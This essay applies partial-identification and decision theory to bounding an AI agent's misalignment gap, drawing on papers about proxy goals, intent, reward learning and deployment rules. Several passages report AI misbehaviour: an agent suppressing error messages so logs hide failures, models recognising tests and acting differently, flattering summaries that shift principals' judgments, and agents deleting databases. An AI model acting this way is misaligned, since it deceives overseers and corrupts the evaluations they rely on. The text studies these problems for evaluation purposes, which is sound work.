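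Testing the agent in more environments is a safer way to narrow the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding data from an environment where part of the change has already happened never widens the bounds. A company that plans to give its agent new tools and new customers at once would learn something useful by first introducing the tools alone.

### When the change itself is unknown

The observer knew what the second drug would do. If the agent instead learns only that something will affect blood pressure, and not how, the preference gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, regardless of the training data. Any patient's blood pressure might now be at a level at which nobody has observed that patient, so no past result is certain to carry over. An evaluator who is told only that "the agent will face different customers" has the same problem, because the description doesn't say how the customers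 will differ.

Some information about the new environment helps narrow the bounds. Suppose the agent will treat an older population, and both it and the observer know that 90% of those patients are at level A. For patients at that level, the paper's formula puts the gap between about −0.55 and 1, which still doesn't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues note that this formula doesn't always give the tightest bounds.

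The range also widens if the agent is only roughly right about its training environment. In one test, the agent's beliefs could differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability it gives to any event. A random search of beliefs within that limit found gaps from −0.55 to 0.88. The exact limits are −0.6 and 0.9, because the agent could underrate one treatment by 10 percentage points and overrate the other by the same amount. Random search can miss such extremes, so the bounds it produces may be slightly too narrow.

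### When the agent pursues a proxy

So far the observer has known what the agent wants. In practice, training may have given it a different goal that happened to go along with the intended one. Suppose the medical AI cares about its own notion of a healthy patient instead of the recovery its designers measured. Bellot and colleagues assume that when a patient recovers, the AI's notion also counts that patient as healthy with a probability of at least $\alpha$. The bounds on the preference gap become

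$$\alpha P_{d_1}(z,Y=1) - 1 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 1 - \alpha P_{d_0}(z,Y=1)$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the gap is between −0.64 and 0.82. The paper writes the upper bound as −0.82 because it states it as a lower bound on the preference for treatment 0. If $\alpha$ is 0, the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, and the range is −1 to 1.

Even $\alpha=1$ gives a range of −0.6 to 0.8, wider than the original −0.4 to 0.8, because the assumption requires the agent to approve of patients who recover but lets it approve of any number who don't. If the agent also mistakes at most 10% of unrecovered patients at level A for healthy ones, the range with $\alpha=0.9$ narrows to between −0.46 and 0.82. So an evaluator who wants to predict how an agent with a proxy goal will act should check how often the proxy rewards failures as well as how often it misses successes.

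These bounds concern the agent's choice, so they don't measure the misalignment gap. An agent with an odd notion of health may still choose the better treatment, and one that cares only about recovery may choose the worse one because its model of the world is wrong. To bound the gap in the new environment, the company would also have to bound how well each choice turns out for the principal.

### How much harm an average can hide

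Suppose the agent chooses treatment 1 because it cures more people. Some patients may still do worse than they would have done with treatment 0. On a common philosophical account, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. When each patient either recovers or doesn't, the share harmed by choosing $d$ over a baseline $d_0$ is

$$\Omega = P(Y_{d_0}=1,\; Y_d=0)$$

where $Y_d$ is the patient's outcome under decision $d$. Even a perfect randomised trial can't reveal this share, because no patient receives both treatments. It reveals only how many recover with each one.

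The Fréchet inequalities bound the probability that two events both happen when only their separate probabilities are known:

$$\max\{0, P(A)+P(B)-1\} \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A), P(B)\}$$

Let $A$ be recovery under the baseline, with probability $p_0$, and let $B$ be failure to recover under the chosen treatment, with probability $1-p_d$. Substituting these gives

$$\max\{0, p_0-p_d\} \;\le\; \Omega \;\le\; \min\{p_0, 1-p_d\}$$

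Bellot and colleagues define harm in the same way, but the bounds printed in their Theorem 6, $\max\{0, p_d+p_0-1\}$ and $\min\{p_d,p_0\}$, are bounds on the share of patients who would recover under both treatments. If both treatments always worked, the printed formula would put the share harmed at 100%, although nobody would be harmed.

In the training environment, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore harms between 0% and 40% of patients, while choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60%. The blood pressure records narrow the first range to between 0% and 20%. Treatment 1 cures everyone at level A, so it can harm only patients at level B who would have recovered with treatment 0, and they make up 20% of all patients.

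Bellot and colleagues present their theorem as a limit on how much harm the agent believes it causes. The corrected bounds apply to both this believed harm and the actual harm, because a grounded agent is right about how many patients recover with each treatment. The believed and actual harm can still differ. For example, an agent might believe that its choice harms nobody when it harms 20% of patients.

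The same calculation shows that an agent can do better than staff on average and still fail at tasks the staff would have got right. Suppose a company's staff complete 85% of tasks as intended and a new agent completes 90%. The tasks that only the agent gets wrong could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the total. If those tasks belong to a few important customers, those customers may not care about the better average. The company can often identify these tasks by giving the same work to both the staff and the agent.

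An observer can learn even less from behaviour about whether the agent considers its decision fair in one sense, which is that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group, such as a different sex. For any set of records, the range for the difference the agent expects between the two outcomes is a full point wide and includes zero. The observer can therefore never show that the agent believes its decision is unfair in this sense, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

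### Assumptions that a present-day agent may fail

All the predictions about new environments require the agent to have a consistent model and consistent goals, and current language models may have neither. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, changing the prompt shifted a model's apparent goals, so bounds calculated from one prompt may not contain the model's choice under another.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests whatever the benefits. An observer who assumes that such a model simply maximises expected utility will sometimes predict an action it would refuse to take. Bellot and colleagues' method can allow for an agent that overlooks small differences in utility, by ruling out a decision only if another is better by some minimum margin. With a margin of 0.25, knowing that the preference gap is at least 0.2 would no longer be enough to rule out a decision.

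Grounding is also a demanding condition, because it requires the observer's data to include every decision the agent could make. An agent that has never had permission to delete a database provides no evidence of what it expects deletion to achieve, and a company most wants to understand this kind of permission before granting it.

The agent may also recognise a test, as GPT-5.2 usually could in Williams and colleagues' study. If it behaves differently when it recognises one, the evaluator may not know how to describe the change from testing to real use. In the worst case, the change is unspecified, and past behaviour gives no information about how the agent will behave after it.

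The world models in the paper also have no feedback, so an outcome can't influence its own causes. An agent that writes code, reads the error messages and tries again creates many such feedback loops. An analyst can sometimes remove them by treating each step as a separate variable, but the number of unseen combinations then grows quickly, and the bounds tend to widen.

An evaluator could also ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out because an agent's words may not match its later actions. A company can check whether they match by asking the agent for a prediction before each planned change and comparing it with what the agent then does. If the predictions have been accurate, that is some evidence for trusting the next one, though weaker evidence if the next change is of a different kind.

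## Whether there is one intended outcome to bound

The bounds on the company's gap assume that each task had one intended outcome, even if nobody recorded it. But the company may have had no particular outcome in mind, or may have described its intent differently before and after seeing the result. The gap might then have no single true value between 8.5% and 25%.

### What "intended" can mean

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) objects that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence someone expected, or an outcome they would have endorsed. Because nobody can observe intentions directly, the paper argues, an evaluator can easily reconstruct them after the fact and call almost any harmful result unintended. Misalignment then becomes an explanation for every failure, and no test could rule it out.

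Großmann adds that a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that a system was misaligned. An agent might book exactly the flight its principal wanted, and the airline might then cancel it. Großmann's own example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called that system aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, an evaluator who judged by eventual consequences would have to relabel the system as misaligned, and it's unclear how long the evaluator should wait before judging.

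Part of this objection applies to the misalignment gap because the gap is based on outcomes, so the cancelled flight counts as a miss. An evaluator who wants to exclude bad luck can instead ask whether the agent made the right choice given what it could have known. Großmann points out that negligence law also judges an action by what was knowable in advance.

An evaluator can define the several meanings of intent before looking at the results and report one interval for each. Großmann also recommends assessing alignment against targets fixed in advance. Suppose the company does this for its 1,000 tasks and finds that 40 outcomes break the written instructions under every reading. These are the 15 already known among the unjudged tasks and 25 of the 70 that the principal judged to be misses. The principal's verdicts concern what the company was aiming for when it assigned each task. A month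 later, the company looks again at 400 of the outcomes and regrets 60.

| Meaning of intent | What the records show | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 40 outcomes break it and 960 don't | 4% |
| Aim when assigning the task | 85 misses and 165 open tasks | 8.5% to 25% |
| Endorsement a month later | 60 regrets in 400 tasks, with 600 not reviewed again | 6% to 66% |

These results don't conflict, because they describe different quantities. Combining them into a single range of 4% to 66% would misrepresent a choice of definition as a lack of data. More reviewing can narrow the range for endorsement, but the company would still have to decide whether endorsement is what it should care about.

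Endorsement also has a weakness, because the agent can influence it. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. An agent that wrote flattering summaries of its work could reduce the company's regrets without improving the work. To guard against this, the company could write down what it wants for a random sample of tasks before the agent starts.

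Reporting an interval for each meaning is less helpful when the target is "human values", Großmann's broader concern, because people disagree about those values and their intervals might not overlap. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process, but Großmann replies that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. The problem is easier for a company delegating its own paperwork, though two managers may still want different things from the same task, and someone has to decide whose verdict counts.

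### Unknown intents and acceptable sets

Even when everyone agrees on the meaning of intent, the principal may be equally happy with several outcomes. "Book a hotel near the venue" could come from someone who has a particular hotel in mind or from someone who would take any of the five nearby. If the principal wanted a particular hotel and nobody knows which, the evaluator can only bound the loss. If the principal would have accepted any hotel in a set $A$, the loss is

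$$\min_{y \in A} L(Y, y)$$

which is zero whenever the agent's booking $Y$ is in the set. An evaluator who knows the set knows this loss exactly, so there is nothing to bound.

The company's 165 open tasks may include both kinds. Suppose it finds that on 100 of them it would have been happy with every reading of its instructions. Those 100 are successes, and the gap is between 8.5% and 15%. If the same were true of all 165, the gap would be exactly 8.5%. An evaluator who assumes that there is a specific wish behind every vague instruction will therefore report bounds that are too wide, while one who assumes that the principal would always accept any reading could overlook as many as 165 failures.

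Sometimes the evaluator knows only part of the acceptable set. The principal might clearly have accepted three of the hotels and rejected a hostel, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a fourth hotel. A booking there can't be classed as aligned or misaligned, so the company needs bounds again.

The way evaluators ask for the intended outcome can also make it look as if there is only one when there are several. Suppose a principal likes two hotels equally and, when asked to name one, picks at random. If the agent also picks at random, the two will agree half the time. An evaluator who counts each disagreement as a miss will report a gap of 50%, even though either hotel would have satisfied the principal.

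### What a forced choice leaves out

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of AI output where a rater may consider more than one answer correct. They call this "rating indeterminacy" in the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic, for example, must pick one answer under a forced choice, but can mark every answer that seems reasonable with a response set.

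With only "yes" and "no" available, let $\theta_Y$ be the share of raters who would accept only "yes", $\theta_N$ the share who would accept only "no", and $\theta_B$ the share who would accept both. If a fraction $f$ of the raters who accept both pick "yes" when forced, the share of "yes" answers is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_Y + f\,\theta_B$$

Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic, and 30% answer "yes". Perhaps 30% accept only "yes" and 70% accept only "no", or perhaps 60% accept both answers and toss a coin, while the other 40% accept only "no". Both explanations produce the same split, so adding more raters would not show which is true. But the share of raters who would accept "toxic" as a description is 30% under the first explanation and 60% under the second. A filter that removes a comment when at least half of raters would accept that description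 should therefore keep this comment under the first explanation and remove it under the second.

Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices identify the distribution of response sets only when the question offers as many options as there are possible response sets. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it adds a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item on a question with enough options was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings per item on a question with too few.

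They then compared five AI judges, all now old, on a public dataset of online comments. The data distinguish three answers from human raters: "very toxic", "toxic", and "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody knows how many of the raters who gave the last answer would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values for that number. For each value, they calculated how often a judge would agree with the raters on whether to remove a comment.

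| Share who would also have accepted "toxic" | Judge that best matched the majority answer (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | Best judge for removal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 10% | 66% | 66% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 20% | 68% | 68% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 30% | 55% | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 42% | 100% (Mistral Small) |

The usual method of choosing a judge, by its agreement with the majority answer, works well in this test up to a share of 20%. At 30%, it selects a judge whose agreement is about a third lower than that of the best available judge. Mistral Small's agreement rises from 6% at a share of zero to 100% at 40%. This could happen if it flagged almost every comment and the assumption changed the proportion of toxic comments from very few to nearly all, but the published table can't confirm this.

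This also affects bounds that depend on a judge's minimum accuracy, because sensitivity and specificity are defined relative to correct labels. If the labels come from forced choices on questions with several reasonable answers, a judge may seem inaccurate for giving an answer the raters would have accepted.

### Rewards that the same data can't separate

A developer can try to learn what the principal values instead of asking for a verdict on each outcome. The data are usually demonstrations of a task or comparisons between two attempts at it, and the result is a reward function that can score new outcomes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions a developer could never tell apart using such data. Following Manski, they describe this ambiguity instead of making assumptions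 that would remove it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. A change called potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and on a journey the railway station has a $\Phi$ of 10 and everywhere else has 0. Arriving at the station earns an extra 9. Leaving it costs 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the time of arrival. The bonus and the cost cancel out, so passing through the station is no more or less attractive than before. The best route is the same under both reward functions, and watching someone take it can't reveal which one they have.

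A developer who only wants the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, can use any reward function that fits the data if all such functions lead to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study meet this condition if the system is used in the environment the data came from.

Error-free comparisons don't always determine a single intended outcome. Suppose a person always prefers A to B and B to C. These preferences fit values of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, but they also fit 10, 1 and 0. Suppose an agent must then choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5 on average. The agent should choose B if it is worth 9, but gamble if B is worth 1.

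Oddly, people who make mistakes can reveal more. In a common model, the probability that someone prefers the second of two attempts is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_2-G_1)}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the attempts and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With $\beta=1$, a person picks B over C 73% of the time if B is worth 1 more, and 99.99% of the time if it is worth 9 more. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how large the differences are.

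Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that in practice the assumed form will always be at least slightly wrong. An evaluator who doesn't know $\beta$ also can't determine the scale of the reward. A $\beta$ of 1 with a difference of 9 produces the same choices as a $\beta$ of 3 with a difference of 3. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an evaluator who measures the misalignment gap as an average loss of reward would get a gap three times as large in the first case.

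The ambiguity gets much worse when the system moves to a new environment. Suppose that in training an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 5. The rewards for reaching the two states could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 1,005 and −995. If the action always leads to the first state in the new environment, its reward there could be 10, 0 or 1,005. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, an action's average reward could be any number wherever its consequences differ from those in training. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state the agent reaches, as they do in this example.

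### When the principal sees only part of what happened

A principal who judges every task may still see only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what can be learned from people's comparisons when they have to guess at the rest of what happened.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA. It can add a command that hides error messages. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent used the command. Suppose a person who sees this log believes there is a 10% chance that the agent hid errors. They will value the log at

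$$0.9\,G_{\text{visible}} + 0.1\,G_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $G_{\text{visible}}$ is the value to them of a successful installation with error messages left on, and $G_{\text{hidden}}$ is its value with error messages hidden. If their comparisons with other logs put this average at 5, all of the following values fit.

| Success with errors visible | Success with errors hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|
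| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | −4 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 |

A person with values of 6 and −4 strongly objects to hidden errors, but a training process that settled on 4 and 14 would teach the agent to hide them whenever it could. The person would answer every comparison the same way under all three sets of values, so more comparisons can't show which set is theirs.

Lang and colleagues' theorem describes this ambiguity in general. Let $B$ be a matrix in which each row lists the probabilities that a person assigns to the possible histories after seeing a particular log. Two sets of values produce the same feedback exactly when, apart from a constant, they differ by some $G'$ with

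$$B\,G' = 0$$

where $G'$ must also be something that rewards for individual states could add up to. In the example, moving from 5 and 5 to 6 and −4 changes the values by 1 and −9, and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$.

Seeing only part of what happened doesn't always leave such ambiguity. In another example, an agent installs Python and then a library called NumPy. By default, the log shows nothing for NumPy both when it installs successfully and when the agent skips it. The person's feedback still determines the value of every history up to a constant. The person's beliefs would hide only one kind of change in those values, and no set of rewards for individual states could produce that change.

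Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with simulated people. Standard training never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for what the person could see found it in three of the four. They attribute that method's one failure to remaining ambiguity and one of its successes to luck. The method also requires a model of what people believe when they see each log. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in that model cause only small errors in the result.

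The company could have the same problem with its 700 verdicts. Suppose reviewers saw only the agent's own log for 200 of the 630 tasks they marked as successes. If the log could have concealed a failure, the outcomes of those 200 tasks are unknown again, and the upper bound on the gap rises from 25% to 45%. To lower it, someone would have to check the actual results.

### What people write and what they choose

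A principal's instructions may also differ from their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. They tested in an experiment whether an AI agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose.

The 267 participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and measured how often it predicted the new choices.

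| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from their earlier choices | 73% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is small but statistically significant. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. Since Claude's instructions worked better than the participants' own, the main problem seems to be that people struggle to put their preferences into words. They also struggled to tell which method suited them, as only 56% delegated to the more accurate agent when the two differed, which is not significantly better than guessing. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

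The agent with the instructions and the agent with the choices made different predictions 25% of the time. On a quarter of these tasks, then, an evaluator who infers a person's intent from their instructions would disagree with one who infers it from their earlier choices. An agent that has both kinds of information must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

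Ellis and Huang treat the participants' new choices as the truth, which is a decision about what intent means. Their figures also don't directly measure misalignment gaps. The agent that had the earlier choices was right 99% of the time on easy questions, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, but only 69% of the time on hard ones. On some hard questions the participant may have been almost indifferent, in which case either lottery would have been acceptable.

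People's choices can also conflict with principles they would endorse. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, so under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the preference shouldn't reverse. Three-quarters of participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind.

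Ellis and Huang count an agent as correct if it predicts such a reversal. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, would probably want the agent to avoid the reversal. They argue that people are reasonably good at defining rational principles but rather bad at following them, so developers should align AI with principles set in advance rather than with observed behaviour. More data on choices can't settle this disagreement. An evaluator can report a gap for each target, and the difference between the two gaps would show how much the choice of target matters.

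### Intent as a collection of requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent intent as a large collection of specific requirements. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory, which studies when success on a sample of examples carries over to new ones. They ask when success on some requirements carries over to others.

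Each requirement consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ for the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements come from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and the score of a system $h$ is the probability that it violates one drawn at random:

$$P_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\,E_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\right]$$

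A self-driving car might have to meet one threshold for how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads and another for how often it collides with hazards. It gets no credit for beating a threshold, so better driving on ordinary roads can't make up for too many collisions. Thresholds also suit principals who would accept many different outcomes, since any behaviour within the limits passes.

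Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show how to test a finished system on requirements it hasn't met before. The tester draws $n$ requirements at random, tries the system on $k$ new examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within every threshold. Losses run from 0 to 1. Suppose the tester wants to catch a system that exceeds the threshold by more than $\gamma$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of all requirements, and will tolerate a probability $\delta$ of accepting such a system by mistake. It is enough to use

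$$k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that means 35 examples of each of 120 requirements, or 4,200 in all. This is feasible for many systems, and the guarantee holds however the developer trained the system.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a "mis-alignment gap", which measures how much worse a system does on the whole population of requirements than on those used in training. Unlike the average shortfall from intent, this gap is zero for a system that fails equally badly on both.

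The test assumes someone can calculate the loss on every example. If 30% of the verdicts for each requirement are missing, the system's average loss on each requirement could be anywhere in a range 0.3 wide, three times the margin of 0.1. An evaluator can still sort the requirements by whether the missing verdicts could change the result. Suppose the system meets 12 of 20 requirements and violates 3 whatever the missing verdicts are, while the results for the other 5 depend on those verdicts. The system then violates between 15% and 40% of the requirements.

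The result also depends on how someone divides the intent into requirements. If a system fails one requirement out of ten, its violation rate is 10%. Adding nine rewordings of that requirement to the list raises the rate to 10 out of 19, or 53%, although the system hasn't changed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that near-duplicates are a problem and that each requirement's weight determines its importance.

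They leave open how to construct a collection that faithfully represents what people want. They suggest, among other things, having an AI agent propose requirements and search for missing ones, though it may overlook the same things as the system under test. Drawing more requirements from the same collection can't make up for one that nobody thought to include. If the company's list didn't mention deleting databases, an agent that deletes them could pass all 120 tests.

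## What to decide when the answer is an interval

Once the company has settled what counts as a miss, it still has to decide whether to use the agent. Suppose a success is worth 1, a miss costs 5, and not deploying the agent is worth 0. With a gap of $\Delta$, the average payoff per task is

$$(1-\Delta) - 5\Delta = 1 - 6\Delta$$

so deployment pays if the gap is below one in six, or 16.7%. At the 10% point estimate, the payoff is 0.40 per task and the company should deploy. But the bounds from verdicts alone, 7% to 37%, put the payoff anywhere from 0.58 to −1.22.

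Decision theorists agree that nobody should pick an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. If the company trusts its AI judge to meet the minimum accuracy assumed earlier, this principle is enough to make the decision. The gap is then between 10.3% and 15.0%, and the payoff falls from 0.38 to 0.10 as the gap grows, so deploying is better than not deploying across the whole range. With the wider bounds, each option is better in some cases, so the company needs a rule for choosing between them. Manski warns that such a rule can make the choice reasonable but not optimal.

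| Evidence | Gap | Payoff | Maximin | Uniform prior | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 7% to 37% | −1.22 to 0.58 | Don't deploy | Don't deploy | Deploy on 32% of tasks |
| Verdicts and instructions | 8.5% to 25% | −0.50 to 0.49 | Don't deploy | Don't deploy, barely | Deploy on 49% of tasks |
| Verdicts and AI judge | 10.3% to 15.0% | 0.10 to 0.38 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy on all tasks |

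### Maximin

Write $w(c,s)$ for the payoff of option $c$ if the true state of affairs is $s$. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case:

$$\max_c \min_s w(c,s)$$

The worst case is −1.22 for deploying and 0 for not deploying, so a company that follows maximin does not deploy the agent. The rule needs no probabilities and guarantees a minimum payoff, so it is attractive when a loss would be ruinous.

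The usual objection to maximin, which Dominitz and Manski trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, is that it is too pessimistic. A company following maximin would turn down a payoff range of −0.01 to 0.90. It would also have no reason to collect evidence, since in the worst case every new verdict is a miss. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of problems, if a policy maker has to fix a rule before seeing the data, the maximin rule is to keep the status quo whatever the data are.

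### Expected value under a prior

A Bayesian puts a probability distribution, called a prior, on the possible states and picks the option with the highest average payoff:

$$\max_c E[w(c,s)]$$

If every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely among the 300 unjudged tasks, the expected gap is 22% and the expected payoff of deploying is −0.32. With the bounds from verdicts and instructions, a uniform prior gives an expected gap of 16.75% and an expected payoff of −0.005, practically a tie.

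Dominitz and Manski's objection that priors often lack a credible basis applies here too. A uniform prior implies that about half of the unjudged tasks missed, when only a tenth of the judged ones did, so it is less neutral than it may look. Suppose a manager instead thinks there is a 50% chance that unjudged tasks miss exactly as often as judged ones, and otherwise keeps the uniform prior. The expected miss rate among unjudged tasks is then 30%, and deploying has an expected payoff of 0.04. The manager would therefore deploy under this prior but not under the uniform one, though both sound modest.

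A Bayesian can reply that the company doesn't need to specify a whole distribution, because the payoff depends on the unjudged tasks only through their miss rate $m$. The payoff is $0.58 - 1.8m$, so the company should deploy if it expects $m$ to be below about 32%. Anyone who makes the decision has to form an expectation about $m$, even if they don't call it a prior.

This reply is persuasive for a choice with one unknown, but less so when tasks differ in type and severity, because the company then needs an expectation it can defend for each kind of miss.

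### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_c \max_s \left[\max_d w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right]$$

If the company deploys, its largest regret is 1.22, which occurs if all 300 unjudged tasks missed. If it doesn't deploy, its largest regret is 0.58, which occurs if none of them did. If it had to choose one or the other, it would not deploy.

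It can do better by giving the agent only a share $\delta$ of the tasks, picked at random. Its regret is then $0.58(1-\delta)$ in the best case and $1.22\,\delta$ in the worst, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$\delta = \frac{0.58}{0.58+1.22} \approx 32\%$$

The largest regret falls to 0.39. The 32% matches the Bayesian's cut-off because the payoff falls linearly as $m$ rises, so the share of tasks equals the share of the range in which deployment is worthwhile. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) shows that minimax regret always splits a choice between two options when either could be better, whereas a Bayesian never needs to.

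Manski favours the rule because it measures how far a decision could fall short of the best one available. It also weighs both kinds of error, rejecting a good agent and accepting a bad one, by the loss each would cause. Splitting the tasks limits the loss from either error.

A Bayesian would object that the 32% depends entirely on two extreme cases that hardly anyone believes. Another objection is that adding an option the company doesn't choose can change its choice between the others. Suppose it must deploy fully or not at all, and a supplier then offers to let the agent do three times as much work on the same terms. That offer's payoff is between −3.66 and 1.74. The largest regret from not deploying rises to 1.74, while the largest regret from deploying at the original scale is still 1.22. The company therefore turns down the offer but now deploys at the original scale, which it had rejected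 before.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses an axiom that limits this problem. Under the axiom, adding an option can't change the choice among the original ones if, in every state, at least one of the original options is still among the best. The axiom doesn't apply here, because tripling the work would be strictly best if the agent is good. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a missed opportunity should count as a loss.

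Splitting also assumes that what happens on one task doesn't affect the others. An agent that deletes a customer database also harms the tasks the company did not give it. When the data are noisy and the bounds are wide enough, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many minimax-regret rules, which can lead to meaningfully different choices from the same data. They single out the one that randomises least often, since many organisations would find it hard to randomise a policy.

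A company that can't settle on one prior could use several. If it expects $m$ to be between 10% and 40%, the expected payoff ranges from 0.40 to −0.14, and minimising the largest expected regret means giving the agent 74% of tasks. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) shows that with several priors, a plan made before seeing the data generally differs from the choice that looks best afterwards. The company should therefore decide in advance whether it will follow the plan or choose again once it has the data.

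### How wrong an assumption can be

The breakdown point is where an assumption becomes too weak to support the decision. Deployment stops being worthwhile once unjudged tasks miss the intended outcome more than about 32% of the time, or 3.2 times as often as judged tasks. If we take the written instructions into account, deployment is worthwhile as long as no more than 81 of the 165 open tasks missed the intended outcome.

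That leaves a lot of room for error if reviewers skipped tasks because they were busy, but less if they skipped the awkward ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between skipping and missing, the selection model gave a miss rate of 34%, just past the breakdown point.

If the company relies on its AI judge, the breakdown point is a sensitivity of about 0.62, the minimum at which the case for deployment holds. The judge's specificity doesn't matter for this decision, because it affects only the lower bound on the gap. The judge caught 53 of the 70 known misses, which puts the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity at about 0.64. The case for deployment therefore narrowly survives sampling error, but it would fail if the judge's sensitivity were modestly lower on the unjudged tasks.

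Montiel Olea and colleagues propose a related measure, the largest amount of unobserved confounding at which a policy maker should still adopt the better-looking policy without hedging. If we treat the company's records as exact, the company should start hedging when the highest miss rate it considers possible exceeds 32%. If that rate is 40%, minimax regret would assign 81% of tasks to the agent.

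The company can also vary the assumed cost of a miss. If a miss costs $c$, deployment is worthwhile when the gap is below $1/(1+c)$. With bounds of 8.5% to 25%, the company should deploy if $c$ is below 3 and shouldn't if it is above about 10.8, whatever happened on the open tasks. The missing verdicts could change the decision only if $c$ is between those values.

### What another verdict is worth

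A verdict is valuable only if it could change the decision. For a Bayesian who would otherwise not deploy, the value of new verdicts is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max\{0,\; E[\text{payoff} \mid x]\}$$

where $x$ is the number of misses they reveal. Suppose the company starts from the uniform prior, ignores the instructions, and has the principal judge $n$ of the 300 unjudged tasks, picked at random. Every value of $x$ from 0 to $n$ is then equally likely, and after seeing $x$ misses the company expects a miss rate of $(x+1)/(n+2)$ among tasks of this kind. The table gives the value in successes per 1,000 future tasks, if the mix of work stays the same.

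| New verdicts | Chance that the company deploys | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 43 |
| 10 | 27% | 76 |
| 60 | 31% | 90 |
| Enough to know $m$ exactly | 32% | 93 |

A single verdict has no value here, because even a success would lower the expected miss rate only to 33%, which is still too high. Two successes would lower it to 25%. If each review takes effort worth half a success, the first ten are worth many times the effort. The next fifty take effort worth 25 successes and add only 14 successes per 1,000 tasks, so they are worthwhile only if the agent will do at least 1,800 more tasks.

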